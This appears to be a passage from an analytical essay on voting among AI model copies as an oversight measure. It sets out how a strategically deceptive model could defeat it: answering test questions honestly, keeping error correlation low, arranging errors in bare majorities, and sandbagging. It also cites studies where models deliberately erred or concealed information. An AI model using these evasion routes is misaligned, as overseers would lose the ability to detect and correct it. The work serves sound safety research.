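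Dietrich and List (2002), in *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*, derived a similar floor for honest jurors. Condorcet's theorem assumes that each juror has a separate source of information about the defendant. In a real trial, all jurors see the same evidence, which may be misleading. For example, the wind may have carried an innocent person's hair to the crime scene. Dietrich and List assume that each juror is more likely than not to interpret the evidence as an ideal observer would. As the jury grows, the probability of a correct majority then approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading, and adding jurors cannot raise it further. For copies of a deceptive model, the shared judgment about gain corresponds to the misleading evidence.

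Engineers have used similar mathematics for half a century. In the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975, a fraction β of a component's failures have a cause that disables all its duplicates at the same time. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, work through two safety systems, one with three sensors of which two must work and another with two sensors of which one must work. If λ is a sensor's failure rate and τ the time between inspections, the first system's average chance of failing when needed is approximately

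((1 − β)λτ)² + βλτ/2.

For the second system, the first term is a third as large and the second term is unchanged. Changing the voting rule affects only the part due to independent failures.

In the example with q = 1%, a copy's total error rate is 0.109, of which 0.01 is shared, so β is about 9%. The checklist in IEC 61508, a widely used safety standard, gives values of 1% to 10% for sensors, so a β of 9% would not surprise a safety engineer. But engineers can estimate β from operating records and inspections. The blocked pipe that disables two pressure sensors is as likely to be blocked during an inspection as at any other time, but a model may behave differently when it is being inspected.

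### Why measurements can miss it

One might hope to notice deliberate errors by measuring the error correlation between copies, but in this example the correlation is small. Each copy is wrong 10.9% of the time. Two copies are both wrong on the 1% of questions where they err deliberately and on 1% of the remaining 99%, which makes 1.99% in all. Independent errors at the same rate would coincide on 0.109² = 1.19% of questions. The correlation is therefore

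r = (0.0199 − 0.0119) / (0.109 × 0.891) ≈ 0.08,

or, in general, r = q(1 − p) / (q + (1 − q)p).

A correlation of 0.08 looks excellent compared with real models, since the nine judges from different developers averaged 0.39. At 0.08, eleven copies are equivalent to six independent votes. Fitting the one-factor committee model to this correlation would predict an error floor of about 0.3%, but the true floor is 1%. The prediction is too low because the model assumes that the copies' shared tendency to err varies smoothly from question to question, while here it is concentrated entirely on one question in a hundred.

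Deliberate errors are even harder to detect in an average when they are rarer. If the copies err deliberately on one question in a thousand, r falls to about 0.009. Distinguishing that from zero with two copies would take tens of thousands of questions. Yet a vote of eleven such copies would be wrong more than four times as often as a vote of eleven honest ones.

Counting the questions that every copy gets wrong is a much better test. On 1,000 questions with known answers, five copies that deliberately err on the same 1% of questions would all be wrong on about ten. Honest copies with independent errors would all be wrong on only one question across a hundred such tests. A sample of 300 questions would include at least one deliberate error about 95% of the time.

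This works only if the model errs deliberately as often on test questions as it does in use, and a strategically deceptive model has reason not to. It gains little by giving a wrong answer to a question whose answer is known, and it runs a high risk of exposure. If it answers every test question honestly, q is zero in the test and the remaining errors are independent. Eleven copies then fail 0.03% of the time in the test, but would fail about 35 times as often in use. No statistic from the test can reveal a floor, because the test data contain none.

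Kimi K2.6 behaved this way on the data-analysis questions, making deliberate errors only when the questions came with the note. For the same reason, Haroen and colleagues treat tests that tempt a model to misbehave as one-sided. Failing such a test is evidence against the model, but passing may only mean that the model recognised it.

### When an error counts as deliberate

An honest misconception shared by every copy on a panel also puts a floor under the panel's error rate. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that shared weights, data and training may make the mistakes of AI research agents more correlated than those of human researchers, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. The paper treats sabotage and undetected systematic error as separate ways for AI safety research to fail. The vote count looks the same for both, but the remedies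 differ. A misconception about tax rules should also show up in a test on tax rules, and better training may remove it. A model that makes the error deliberately may answer the test correctly and still make the error after the training.

A wrong answer alone does not show why the model gave it. In *From Hallucination to Scheming*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that falsely tells a user that a supplement has strong clinical support. The model may lack the facts, it may have learned to agree with users, or it may have an aim that the user's false belief serves. They call the deception strategic only with evidence that the system pursues an objective, represents misleading the recipient as a way to advance it, and selected the output for that reason.

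A model cannot deliberately get a question wrong unless it could have answered it correctly. Haroen and colleagues therefore counted only questions that the same model had answered correctly when nothing was at stake. They classed an error as deliberate only if a second model read the whole transcript and concluded that the wrong answer was intentional.

Chance is another innocent explanation for an error, and repeated sampling can help rule it out. Shkolnikov measured which answer two open models preferred before one was sampled. On questions where the sampling settings allowed the false answer, about one sampled answer in five was false, although the model had given the true answer a higher probability. A majority vote over more samples would correct such errors, so an error that persists across many copies is unlikely to be due to chance, though it may still be an honest misconception.

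Sometimes a score alone proves that a model used the correct answer in order to avoid it. On four-option questions, a model that ignores the content has an expected score at least as high as the share of questions whose answer is the rarest letter, usually about a quarter. Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?*, asked leading models to perform at a given percentage of their ability. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed above 90% correct when asked for 80% or 60%, but both fell to 1.2% at the lowest levels requested. No model gets nearly 99% of such questions wrong through ignorance or guessing. Any two runs with that score must both be wrong on at least 97% of the questions.

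Gan and colleagues warn that this result is "not a proof of intent", and a model can easily avoid it by keeping its score above chance. Scores in the normal range are much harder to interpret. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained models to underperform and another tried to identify them. Cacioli reports that methods based on accuracy failed because the underperforming models imitated the results of weaker ones.

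The most informative evidence that an error is deliberate is how its frequency changes with what the model would gain from it. Shkolnikov set up a stock-trading story in which a manager asks whether the model received inside information. When the manager did not already know, the preference for concealing it was 33 percentage points higher in one model and 13 points higher in the other than when the manager knew. A false answer can mislead only someone who does not know the truth, so this difference is a sign of deception that ordinary inaccuracy would not produce. The effect depended heavily on wording. It was 59 and 25 points with positively framed questions, but 8 and 1 with negatively framed ones.

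A model's written reasoning can add evidence that its errors were deliberate. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes a model that had the goal of advancing mathematics and learned that scoring above 50% would prevent its deployment. It scored lower than it did without that condition, and its reasoning explicitly mentioned the need to underperform. Confessions made afterwards are weaker evidence. In *Did you lie?* (2026), a version of Llama 3.3 with no known habit of underperforming falsely confessed to it in answer to 3 of 11 questions on the subject. A smaller Llama model did so on 6, while three other ordinary models correctly denied it every time.

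Even an error that passes all these tests may not serve an aim of the model's own. In most of these experiments the prompt supplied the aim, so they show what copies do once they have an aim but leave open how often training produces one. Shkolnikov found that the source of the plan matters too, since giving the models an explicit concealment strategy raised their preference for concealing by 48 and 24 points over giving them only an objective and a motive to conceal. Haroen and colleagues had first looked for models that would hide an aim without such help, testing 13 open models in simple scenarios that tempted them to misbehave. None reliably behaved well only because it suspected oversight. Most either refused on grounds of honesty or misbehaved despite recognising the test.

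## How badly a vote can fail when errors are arranged

When every copy errs on the same questions, a panel is wrong exactly as often as one copy. *A Law of Large Numbers for Weighted Majority* extends this to weighted votes and higher winning thresholds, which don't change the error rate because every copy votes the same way.

For the same total number of errors, a vote can fail on more questions when only a bare majority errs on each one than when all the voters err together. In a panel of five, three wrong votes are enough to decide a question, so if all five are wrong, two of those errors could instead have counted toward a wrong result on another question.

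### Counting the wrong votes

Suppose five copies read 60 receipts and each gets six wrong, an error rate of 10% and a total of 30 wrong votes. The panel gets six receipts wrong if all the copies err on the same six, but ten if the wrong votes fall in groups of three, a bare majority. The second arrangement is possible because there are ten ways to choose three copies out of five. If each trio errs together on a different receipt, every copy errs exactly six times.

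The same count works for any odd number n of copies with error rate p. They cast np wrong votes per question on average, and a wrong majority takes at least (n + 1)/2 of them. The share of questions that the panel gets wrong therefore cannot exceed the first number divided by the second:

vote error ≤ 2np/(n + 1),

or 1 where the formula gives more than 1. The argument assumes nothing about independence. It holds for copies with different error rates, if p is their average, and for questions with many possible answers, since a wrong answer can outpoll the correct one only if wrong votes outnumber correct ones. For p = 10%, the three cases compare as follows.

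| Copies | Independent errors | Identical errors | Errors only in bare majorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.8% | 10% | 15% |
| 5 | 0.86% | 10% | 16.7% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 10% | 18.3% |
| 21 | 0.0001% | 10% | 19.1% |

In the last column, adding copies raises the error rate of the vote, but it always stays below 2p, twice the error rate of the average copy, even if conspirators planned the errors in advance. For three machines the limit is 1.5p, half of the 3p in von Neumann's bound. This is somewhat reassuring if the overseer knows p, but p has to be the error rate in actual use, and a strategically deceptive model can keep its error rate lower in tests.

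In *Limits on the majority vote accuracy in classifier fusion*, Kuncheva, Whitaker and colleagues (2003) derived upper and lower limits on the accuracy of a majority vote among classifiers, which are programs that sort items into categories. They call the worst arrangement of errors the pattern of failure. The best arrangement, the pattern of success, puts the correct votes into bare majorities so that none is wasted. With five copies that are each wrong no more than 40% of the time, a suitable arrangement would remove every error from the vote.

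An earlier paper by the same group, *Is Independence Good For Combining Classifiers?*, lists all 28 ways in which three classifiers can each be right on exactly six of ten items. Depending on the arrangement, the majority vote is right on four to nine items. In twelve arrangements it beats the 64.8% accuracy that independent classifiers would average, and in five it does worse than a single classifier. Three of the arrangements look identical when the classifiers are compared only in pairs.

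| All three right | Two right | One right | None right | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 items | 0 | 6 | 0 | 40% |
| 3 items | 3 | 3 | 1 | 60% |
| 2 items | 6 | 0 | 2 | 80% |

In each row, any two of the classifiers are both right on four items, both wrong on two, and disagree on four, so the error correlation r is about 0.17. Yet the majority is right twice as often in the last row as in the first. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) credits Kaniovski with the general point that majority accuracy can vary widely even when the pairwise correlations are the same.

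This pattern of failure does not require a high correlation between errors. In this pattern, whenever one copy errs, exactly half of the others err too, whatever the size of the panel. At an error rate of 10%, the correlation is therefore r = 0.44, not far above the 0.39 of the nine judges. By the formula for effective votes, five such copies count as 1.8 independent votes, although their majority is wrong more often than any one of them.

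Honest models' errors seem to be far from this pattern. Li and Hai used their one-factor committee model to calculate how voting would affect agents that are wrong 20% of the time, given the correlations between open models from different families. In most cases, the error rate of an unlimited committee would be between 21% and 90% of a single agent's. It would be 100% if all members made identical errors and 200% if the errors were arranged in bare majorities. But their model cannot produce a figure above 100% when members are usually right, so these results are better evidence of how much less voting helps than expected than of how badly a vote could fail if errors were arranged.

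### Why copies would struggle to arrange it

For the panel to get a receipt wrong by a bare majority, three of the five copies must err and the other two must answer correctly. Copies of one model have the same weights and read the same text, so they have no basis for dividing these roles unless something distinguishes them, such as a message between copies or a number that the software assigns to each. Without such a difference, each copy can only choose its role at random.

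How much could chance achieve? Suppose that on certain occasions each of five copies errs with probability d, independently of the others, and that it never errs otherwise. To keep each copy's overall error rate at 10%, these occasions must make up a share 0.1/d of all questions. Multiplying that share by the binomial chance of a wrong majority gives

vote error = 0.1 × (10d² − 15d³ + 6d⁴).

At d = 1 all copies err together and the vote error is 10%. The vote error peaks at 12.0%, when d ≈ 0.72. Copies that randomise can thus do slightly more damage than copies that always agree, but much less than the 16.7% of the ideal arrangement. Randomising at this rate would also make the errors easier to notice. All five copies would give the same wrong answer on only a fifth of the occasions when they randomise, and on nearly all the others the overseer would see them disagree.

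An overseer can lower the limit on wrong acceptances by requiring more votes. If an answer needs votes from at least k of the n copies, each wrong acceptance uses up at least k wrong votes, so by the same count as before, the rate of wrong acceptances is at most np/k. For five copies with an error rate of 10%, the limit falls from 16.7% with a simple majority to 12.5% with four votes and 10% with all five. Identical errors are therefore the worst case under unanimity. However, five honest copies with independent errors would fail to agree on about 41% of questions. Unanimity also gives no protection against a model whose copies all decide to give the same wrong answer, which they can do without assigning roles.

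### Traitors among the generals

Computer scientists have long designed systems in which some parts may behave maliciously. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Lamport, Shostak and Pease imagined the divisions of an army camped around an enemy city. The generals must agree on a plan and can communicate only by messenger, but some of them may be traitors, who can send any message to anyone. A component with a Byzantine fault may likewise do anything, including conspire with other faulty components.

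The problem reduces to a commander who sends an order to several lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the commander's order. A commander and two lieutenants cannot ensure this if one of the three is a traitor. Suppose the first lieutenant hears "attack" from the commander, but the second says the order was to retreat. Either the second lieutenant is lying or the commander sent two different orders. The first lieutenant cannot tell which, and has to attack in case the commander is loyal. By the same reasoning, a loyal second lieutenant who hears "retreat" from the commander has to retreat. A treacherous commander can therefore make one loyal lieutenant attack and the other retreat.

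Adding a fourth general solves the problem. Each of the three lieutenants passes on the order to the other two, then obeys the majority of the three versions he has. If one lieutenant lies, the two loyal ones still have the true order in two of their three versions. If the commander is the traitor, all the lieutenants are loyal and end up with the same three versions, so they act alike.

In general, it takes 3f + 1 participants to tolerate f traitors. Lamport and colleagues prove by contradiction that fewer are not enough. If 3f generals could tolerate f traitors, then three generals could tolerate one traitor by each simulating f generals, but three generals cannot tolerate one traitor. The requirement disappears if the generals can sign their messages with unforgeable signatures, because a traitor can no longer misreport what a loyal general said.

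A shopkeeper who polls copies of a model has an easier problem than the generals, because the shopkeeper sends every copy the same receipt and counts the votes. For this case, Schneider's *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach* (1990) gives the requirement as 2f + 1 components to tolerate f faulty ones, since f + 1 correct answers outvote f wrong ones. If faulty components merely stop, and do so detectably, f + 1 are enough. In *A Formally Verified Algorithm for Interactive Consistency Under a Hybrid Fault Model* (1993), Lincoln and Rushby distinguish the same two problems, the shopkeeper's and the generals', in flight-control computers. Majority voting masks any failure of a computer if they all do the same work on the same data, but it is not enough when the data come from a single sensor, which may send different readings to different computers.

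A network where answers may be delayed indefinitely again needs more than 3f computers to tolerate f faulty ones. Castro and Liskov explain why in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (1999). A system of n computers cannot wait for more than n − f replies, because the f faulty computers may never answer. But the f computers that haven't replied may only be slow, and the f faulty ones may be among those that have. That would leave n − 2f correct replies, which must outnumber the f faulty ones, so n must exceed 3f.

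If the shopkeeper counts the votes, a majority vote of five copies will be right even when two of them coordinate their lies, provided the other three always answer correctly. Computers running the same deterministic program on the same input do so if the program is correct, but honest copies of a language model make mistakes. If two copies always lie and the other three each err independently 10% of the time, a single mistake is enough to lose a two-option vote, which happens on 27% of questions.

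### Where the limit on traitors comes from

A guarantee of this kind holds whatever the faulty participants do, but only if their number stays within a set limit. Schneider notes that a system built to tolerate a given number of failures may keep working beyond that number, but without any guarantee. Babaoglu, in *On the Reliability of Consensus-Based Fault-Tolerant Distributed Computing Systems* (1987), criticizes designs that take the limit for granted, since a reliability calculation must also cover the cases in which too many parts fail.

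The designer usually sets the limit, f, using the same binomial formula that gives the chance of a wrong majority, but counts faulty computers instead of wrong votes and picks an f that their number is unlikely to exceed. This method assumes that computers turn traitor independently, much as Condorcet needed voters to err independently. In Babaoglu's model, processors become faulty independently and at random times, and only then can they collude or hide their faults until a better moment. Babaoglu justifies the independence by the processors' physical and electrical isolation.

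Isolating computers from one another does not help if they all run copies of a model that is itself malicious. If each of five computers independently has a 1% chance of being corrupted, a majority will be malicious about once in 100,000 cases. But suppose there is a 1% chance that training left a model with an aim that deception would serve. Either every copy has that aim or none does, so the chance of a malicious majority is 1% no matter how many copies vote. Byzantine methods can still protect against outside corruption that reaches only some of the copies.

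Babaoglu notes that seemingly harmless hardware failures twice disrupted the whole Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, for several hours. A single corrupted bit in a message led all the nodes to make the problem worse because of how the network's routing algorithm worked. Babaoglu cites this as a reason to design for arbitrary behaviour. It is an equally good reason to doubt limits on f, the number of misbehaving parts, since a rule that every machine follows can turn one fault into misbehaviour by all of them.

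Castro and Liskov say that for computers to fail independently under attack, each should run a different implementation of the program and a different operating system, and have its own administrator and root password. They suggest N-version programming as one way to get different implementations, though Knight and Leveson had already found that separately written programs do not fail independently. Five copies of a model do not meet the requirement for different implementations, because all five run the same weights.

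The idea has nonetheless attracted people working on AI. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (2025) recommends running several AI models as peers in mission-critical settings and making them reach consensus, instead of relying on the safety of any one model. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) objects that it is unsafe to assume that language models checking each other's work will fail independently, especially if they come from the same family.

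The theorem of Lamport and colleagues requires only the limit on f, not independent failures, but the objection holds because without independence there is little reason to believe the limit will be met. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* proposes measuring how often each pair of checkers fails together and requiring a mixture of models. This is sensible for honest errors but has two weaknesses against deliberate ones. A deceptive model can avoid failing during the measurement, and pairwise failure rates do not determine how accurate the majority is.

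### One party with many votes

A limit on f also assumes that each vote belongs to a separate party. Douceur examined what happens when this assumption fails in *The Sybil Attack* (2002). In a peer-to-peer network, strangers' computers store files or do calculations for each other. A user who does not trust any single stranger can give the same job to several. But the user sees only names on a network, and if one attacker is behind all of them, the user has asked the same party several times and has no real redundancy.

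Douceur argues that without a trusted authority to certify identities, this attack is practically always possible in a large network. Two strangers can directly prove that they are distinct only by doing something that one alone could not. For instance, a user could send each of them a puzzle that takes a lot of computation to solve but almost none to check. An attacker with ten times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can still pass as ten participants. If the user sends the puzzles one after another instead of all at once, the attacker can solve them in turn and pass as any number of participants. Letting accepted participants vouch for new ones does not help either, because a large enough group of attackers can vouch for any number of invented ones.

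If a system can tolerate a fraction φ of its names being faulty, and each attacker can hold g names, it can tolerate only a fraction φ/g of its participants being faulty. For example, a network that tolerates one third of its names being faulty would tolerate only one thirtieth of its participants being faulty if each attacker could hold ten names.

Five copies of a model resemble one party with five names, except that the shopkeeper knows they are the same model and counts them as five anyway. Douceur's puzzles would not expose the problem, because five copies on five computers can solve five puzzles at once. Solving them shows that the copies have separate computing power, but the risk of deliberate error depends on whether they have separate aims. Concealment becomes an issue when someone buys answers from several companies without knowing that they all use the same underlying model. A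 trusted record of which model produced each answer would then serve the same purpose as Douceur's certifying authority.

### Sets that may fail together

If failures come in groups, listing the groups is more natural than limiting the number of failures. *Synchronous Consensus for Dependent Process Failures*, by Junqueira and Marzullo, does this with two kinds of set. A core is a group of computers that will almost certainly not all fail, and removing any one of them would make the failure of all the rest too likely. A survivor set is a group with at least one member in every core, and removing any one of its computers would leave it with no member in some core. In every run, at least one survivor set consists entirely of working computers.

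In one example with six computers, two are robust machines at different sites, with different people in charge. The other four are in one room under one manager, and if one of them fails, they all do. A core consists of the two robust machines and any one of the four, since adding a second machine from the room would not make the group more reliable. A design based on a simple count has to allow for five failures and needs five rounds of messages in the worst case, while one based on cores needs three.

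For malicious failures, the condition that replaces 3f + 1 is that any division of the computers into three groups must leave a core in at least one group. Knowing the dependencies can reduce the number of computers required. In another of their examples, up to two of five computers may fail. The usual rule would require seven computers, but five are enough because only certain pairs can fail together.

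In a simplified version, each computer has a colour. Computers of the same colour tend to fail together, and those of different colours fail independently, so a core contains at most one computer of each colour. If each colour has a 1% chance of failing and the designer wants the chance of a joint failure to be at most one in a million, a core needs computers of three colours. Copies of one model all have the same colour, so they cannot form such a core, however many there are. A panel with three copies each of three models survives deliberate errors by one model, as would a panel with one copy of each. A panel with five copies of one model and one copy each of four others does not survive deliberate errors by the first model, which has five of the nine votes.

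Related work deals with malice more directly. Junqueira and Marzullo point to Malkhi and Reiter's fail-prone systems, which list the sets of computers that may be faulty at the same time. Hirt and Maurer's adversary structures list the sets of participants that may work together to disrupt a calculation or obtain private data. All these approaches require someone to supply the list. Engineers can trace the power supply and software that computers in a building share, but for AI models they would need to know which ones might have acquired the same aim.

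Even the honest errors of different developers' models are far from independent, so giving each developer's models their own colour, though convenient, may be a mistake. A small mistake in the colours can matter a great deal. If three models each independently have a 1% chance of having a deceptive aim, the chance that all three do is one in a million. If there is also a one-in-a-thousand chance that something common to their training gives all three the same deceptive aim, joint failure becomes about a thousand times as likely.

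## What deliberate errors do to a question split into parts

A question that depends on many subanswers gives a deceptive model many places to err, and it may need only one. The shopkeeper who asks five copies about each of 1,000 receipts collects 5,000 answers. If honest mistakes make 1% of them wrong, about 50 are wrong, but the total still has about a 99% chance of being right, because a majority of the five copies must get the same receipt wrong to change it. Five deliberate errors on the photo-storage receipt, 0.1% of all the answers, are certain to make the total wrong, and three would have been enough. If five wrong answers were scattered at random among the 5,000, at least three would fall on the same receipt only about once in 200,000 attempts.

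If the copies deliberately err together on a fraction q of subquestions, and these errors fall independently across the N parts of a large question, the chance that at least one part goes wrong is 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ, however many copies vote. The table shows this chance for 1,000 parts. It also shows how many test questions all the copies would have to answer correctly before an overseer could rule out an error rate of q with 95% confidence, assuming the model behaves the same in tests as in use.

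| Deliberate errors, q | Chance of at least one in 1,000 parts | Test questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 300,000 |

For honest errors, the lead that MAKER required in its votes grew only with the logarithm of the number of steps. For deliberate errors, no lead is large enough, and the rate of such errors that an overseer can tolerate shrinks in proportion to the number of steps. To keep one unusually error-prone step from ruining a long task, Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between samples. That should help when a particular wording confuses the model, but it does little against a deliberate error, because the reworded question is still about the photo service.

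### A false subanswer on its way up

A decomposition can be drawn as a tree, with the original question at the top and the smallest subquestions, the leaves, at the bottom. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model Generated Reasoning* gives the example of whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore. One leaf is the question of when The Shins formed (1996), and the other is when Paramore formed (2004). A combining copy receives the original question with both subanswers and answers "yes". With five votes at each of these three points, the tree uses 15 answers.

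Suppose that all five copies asked about The Shins answer "2006". The vote is unanimous, so the subanswer goes up the tree with no sign of doubt. The combining copies compare 2006 with 2004 and answer "no". Their reasoning is correct, and adding more combining copies would not change the result. An answer of "1999" would also have been false, but the final answer would still have been correct because 1999 also comes before 2004.

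A combining copy could catch the error only if it had learned when the band formed, if another subanswer contradicted the date (an album from 2001, say), or if it could look at the source. In a test from the same paper, an early Claude model inserted a mistake into a randomly chosen step of its own reasoning and wrote the remaining steps afresh. This changed the final answer to 33.6% of questions when the model had answered the subquestions in separate contexts, compared with 9.6% for ordinary step-by-step reasoning. The paper counts this in favour of decomposition because it shows that the final answer depends on the written steps. But the same dependence lets a false subanswer change the final answer, and a mistake chosen for its effect would presumably do so more often than one placed at random.

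Newer models are no better at noticing a false answer when they have nothing to check it against. In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby (2026) had a worker read a short invented story and report its answer to one of five combining models, which did not see the story. With honest workers, the combining models made no errors in 780 trials. When another model had talked the worker into a false answer, they repeated it in 751 of 757 cases. When the combining models were given the story, they again made no errors, although the workers were still fooled. Invented stories are a severe test because the combining models could not check the report against what they already knew, as they sometimes could if it gave a false date for a real band.

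In a second experiment, a strong model relied on a weaker one to read a set of files that included a false record. The weaker model's report mentioned the reasons to doubt the record in 96 of 180 trials. The strong model accepted the false claim in 21 of those 96 trials, and in 54 of the 84 where the report left those reasons out. When the strong model read the files itself, it accepted the claim in 1 of 180 trials. The weaker model was careless or fooled, whereas a deceptive copy would have a motive to leave out anything that might raise doubts.

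Checking the form of a subanswer does not help much either. Santos (2026), in *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, divided the five steps of working out the sales tax on a cross-border transaction among one to five workers. The system coped with timeouts and a failed tool however the work was divided. A single invented record in the correct format lowered accuracy in every arrangement, and most of all where the work was most finely divided. This was a small pilot with 40 synthetic cases, but the result is unsurprising. MAKER's format filter caught confused runs, and a copy that errs on purpose can still pass it by formatting its answer correctly.

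### Reliability amplification

*Reliability Amplification*, an October 2016 essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, addresses how failures accumulate. Christiano wanted to build a slow but capable agent out of many calls to a fast, weaker one, then train a new fast agent to imitate the result, and repeat. Each round makes the agent more capable but less reliable. If ten calls each have a 1% chance of going bad and any bad call spoils the result, the combination is bad almost 10% of the time, and a few more rounds make failure nearly certain. Reliability amplification is meant to reverse this loss by using an agent that usually works to build one that fails much less often but is modestly less capable.

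Christiano describes the starting agent as a policy (a complete rule for responding to inputs) drawn at random. With probability 1 − ε the policy is aligned, meaning it tries to do what its overseers want, and with a small probability ε it is adversarial. His procedure draws three agents, lets them talk for a while, and has each propose an action. The agents then vote on the proposals by approval voting, in which each agent may approve as many as it likes, and the procedure picks at random among the proposals with the most approvals.

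| Adversarial agents among the three | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1 − ε)³ | Good |
| One | 3ε(1 − ε)² | Depends on the vote |
| Two or three | 3ε² − 2ε³ | Bad |

The probability in the last row is the one von Neumann derived for three machines. The middle row decides whether the procedure is worth anything. If the aligned agents cannot tell good proposals from bad, the bad one wins a third of the time, and since this situation has a probability of about 3ε, the failure rate is back at ε. Let s be the chance that the bad proposal wins against two aligned agents. For small ε, the overall failure rate is approximately

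3εs + 3ε².

With ε at 1%, the failure rate is about 1% if s is one third, 0.33% if s is one tenth, and 0.03% if the aligned agents always recognise the bad proposal. In this best case, failure falls from order ε to order ε². Any advantage over chance is useful, because one can repeat the procedure with the improved agents. In the best case, a second round would reduce the failure rate from 0.03% to about 0.00003%.

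Voting can reduce failures by more than decomposition increases them. Splitting a task into ten parts raises the failure rate from ε to about 10ε, and a best-case vote among three such trees brings it to 3(10ε)², or 300ε². This is lower than the original ε if ε is below 1 in 300. Christiano claims more generally that a sufficiently reliable starting agent can become both more capable and more reliable, provided that voting reduces failures more than proportionally.

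He attaches several conditions. The agents must be able to reach a consensus, which is easy when a question has one correct answer but may not be when it has many. In his example, each agent picks at random from 99 good answers and one bad one. If agents with different good answers cannot agree, nothing distinguishes the bad answer from the rest, and the failure rate stays at 1%. A series of decisions is harder, because choosing one agent's first step can commit the group to that agent's plan. If that agent then fails, the others may be unable to continue, so the agents need a plan that any of them can continue.

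The agents' abilities must also be roughly balanced. A superintelligent adversary could talk two well-meaning humans into almost anything, and could propose actions whose flaws they would never find. Finally, arguing about proposals leaves the agents less time for the task.

Copies of one model classifying receipts meet these conditions well, because they have the same abilities and each receipt has one correct answer. But ε² is the probability that two particular agents are both adversarial only if their draws are independent, and that depends on where the randomness comes from.

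If ε comes from random sampling, the runs are independent and squaring ε is justified. If ε is instead the chance that training left a deceptive aim in the weights, either all three copies have it or none do, so the procedure fails with probability ε. The same happens if the model is adversarial on a fraction ε of inputs, since all three copies receive the same input.

Even with three separately trained models, most of the gain is lost if they share a small part of their errors. Suppose ε is 1% and a tenth of it is shared by all three. The best-case failure rate is then about 0.1% + 3 × (0.9%)², or 0.12%, which is four times the rate for independent errors. Further rounds can reduce only the second term.

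### Failures that depend on the input

Christiano saw this limit and excluded such failures from the problem. His definition requires an aligned policy to behave well on every input. He called the separate task of dealing with bad inputs security amplification.

He explains the difference most clearly in *universality and security amplification*, using copies of himself. He imagines that on one day in a million, a copy might feel an irresistible urge to cause destruction. A large group can tolerate this because two copies will rarely feel the urge on the same day. But a clever argument might convince any copy to sabotage the group's work. He calls such an input an attack, and the other copies may not be able to outvote the one it convinces, because it could convince them too. Security amplification therefore tries to make attacks harder to construct by splitting an input into pieces so small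 that no copy sees enough of it to be misled.

For this to work, the pieces have to be simpler than the whole in a sense that matters for safety. Christiano's provisional measure starts from μ(Q), the probability that someone choosing questions at random, by any method that isn't actively malicious, would come up with question Q. The complexity of Q is −log μ(Q), so rare questions count as complex. He assumes that half of the time the person picks a larger question at random and then asks one of the N subquestions that answering it would involve. If a subquestion Q′ could arise from several larger questions Qᵢ, then

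μ(Q′) > Σ μ(Qᵢ) / 2N.

The subquestion is therefore simpler than the question it came from as long as that question accounts for at most 1/(2N) of the combined probability of all the Qᵢ. This means nobody should be able to guess the larger question from the subquestion with much confidence. With 16 subquestions the limit is one in 32, so each must discard about five bits of information, where a bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers. "When did this happen?" is a good subquestion by this measure, because it could come from a question about the causes of the Great Depression or one about the consequences of the Spanish flu.

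Repeated splitting ends in questions too simple to split further, and these have to be safe. Christiano proposes testing them by brute force. Ten people could go through about two million random questions a year. He would feel fairly safe relying on 100 million questions that contained no attack, but not on 10³⁰.

The scheme was designed to protect careful human overseers, and agents trained to imitate them, from inputs that exploit their weaknesses. A strategically deceptive model can misbehave without a clever argument prompting it, even on a question as simple as one about a receipt marked "family photos". A brute-force search wouldn't find such cases if the model answers correctly whenever it suspects a test. Christiano's condition that nobody should be able to guess the larger question is still useful, because a copy of the model would then be unable to tell what its answer is for.

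### What a copy can know from a small subquestion

To err usefully, a copy has to know which final answer would serve its aim and which subanswer would lead to it. Suppose a model wants the answer about the two bands to be "no". The copies asked when The Shins formed aren't told about Paramore. A false date might produce the "no" if it is late enough, but any other false date would achieve nothing. The question might also come from a music quiz or a list of anniversaries, where a wrong date would risk exposure for no gain. A model that chooses carefully when to err would therefore often do best to answer correctly.

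Answering the parts of a question in separate contexts seems to be the best reply to the argument about deliberate errors, and some evidence supports it. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model Generated Reasoning*, a user's suggestion of a wrong answer lowered the model's accuracy by 21.3 points with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, by 29.1 points when the model split the question but answered the parts in a single context, and by only 9.2 points when it answered them in separate contexts. Separate contexts helped because the copies answering the subquestions never saw the suggestion. Those errors came from an honest model's tendency to agree with the user, but a motive for deliberate error can also reach a copy through its context. Kimi K2.6 erred on purpose only when a note accompanied the data-analysis questions, so a decomposition that passed on the data without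 the note would have removed the reason to err.

The protection fails where the subquestion itself reveals what is at stake. A model asked whether a purchase was for business or private use can guess that the answer will go into a set of accounts, and the receipt names the company. A model that aims to promote that company's products does not need to see the other 999 receipts. A model that aims to make the whole task fail does not need to see them either, because almost any error would achieve that, although with many possible wrong answers the copies would also have to settle on the same one. A small context can thus make a deliberate error less likely, but it does not make the copies less likely to err together, since all five see the same few words.

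### What small contexts cost

Withholding context also withholds information that an honest copy could use. *AgentWeave* (2026), which describes a system for splitting up requests to language models, gives the example of a question about the film *We're No Angels*. The request states that the film centred on three escaped convicts, two of them played by Peter Ustinov and Aldo Ray, and then asks who played the third. If it is split at the full stop, the first half contains no question and the second no longer names the film. Christiano accepts that some abilities will be lost. If no copy may see a whole French sentence, the translation gets worse, and after enough splitting the group may be reduced to looking up words in a dictionary. He hopes that such an "impoverished overseer" could still reach good answers by reasoning and using outside sources of expertise, but leaves open whether it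 could.

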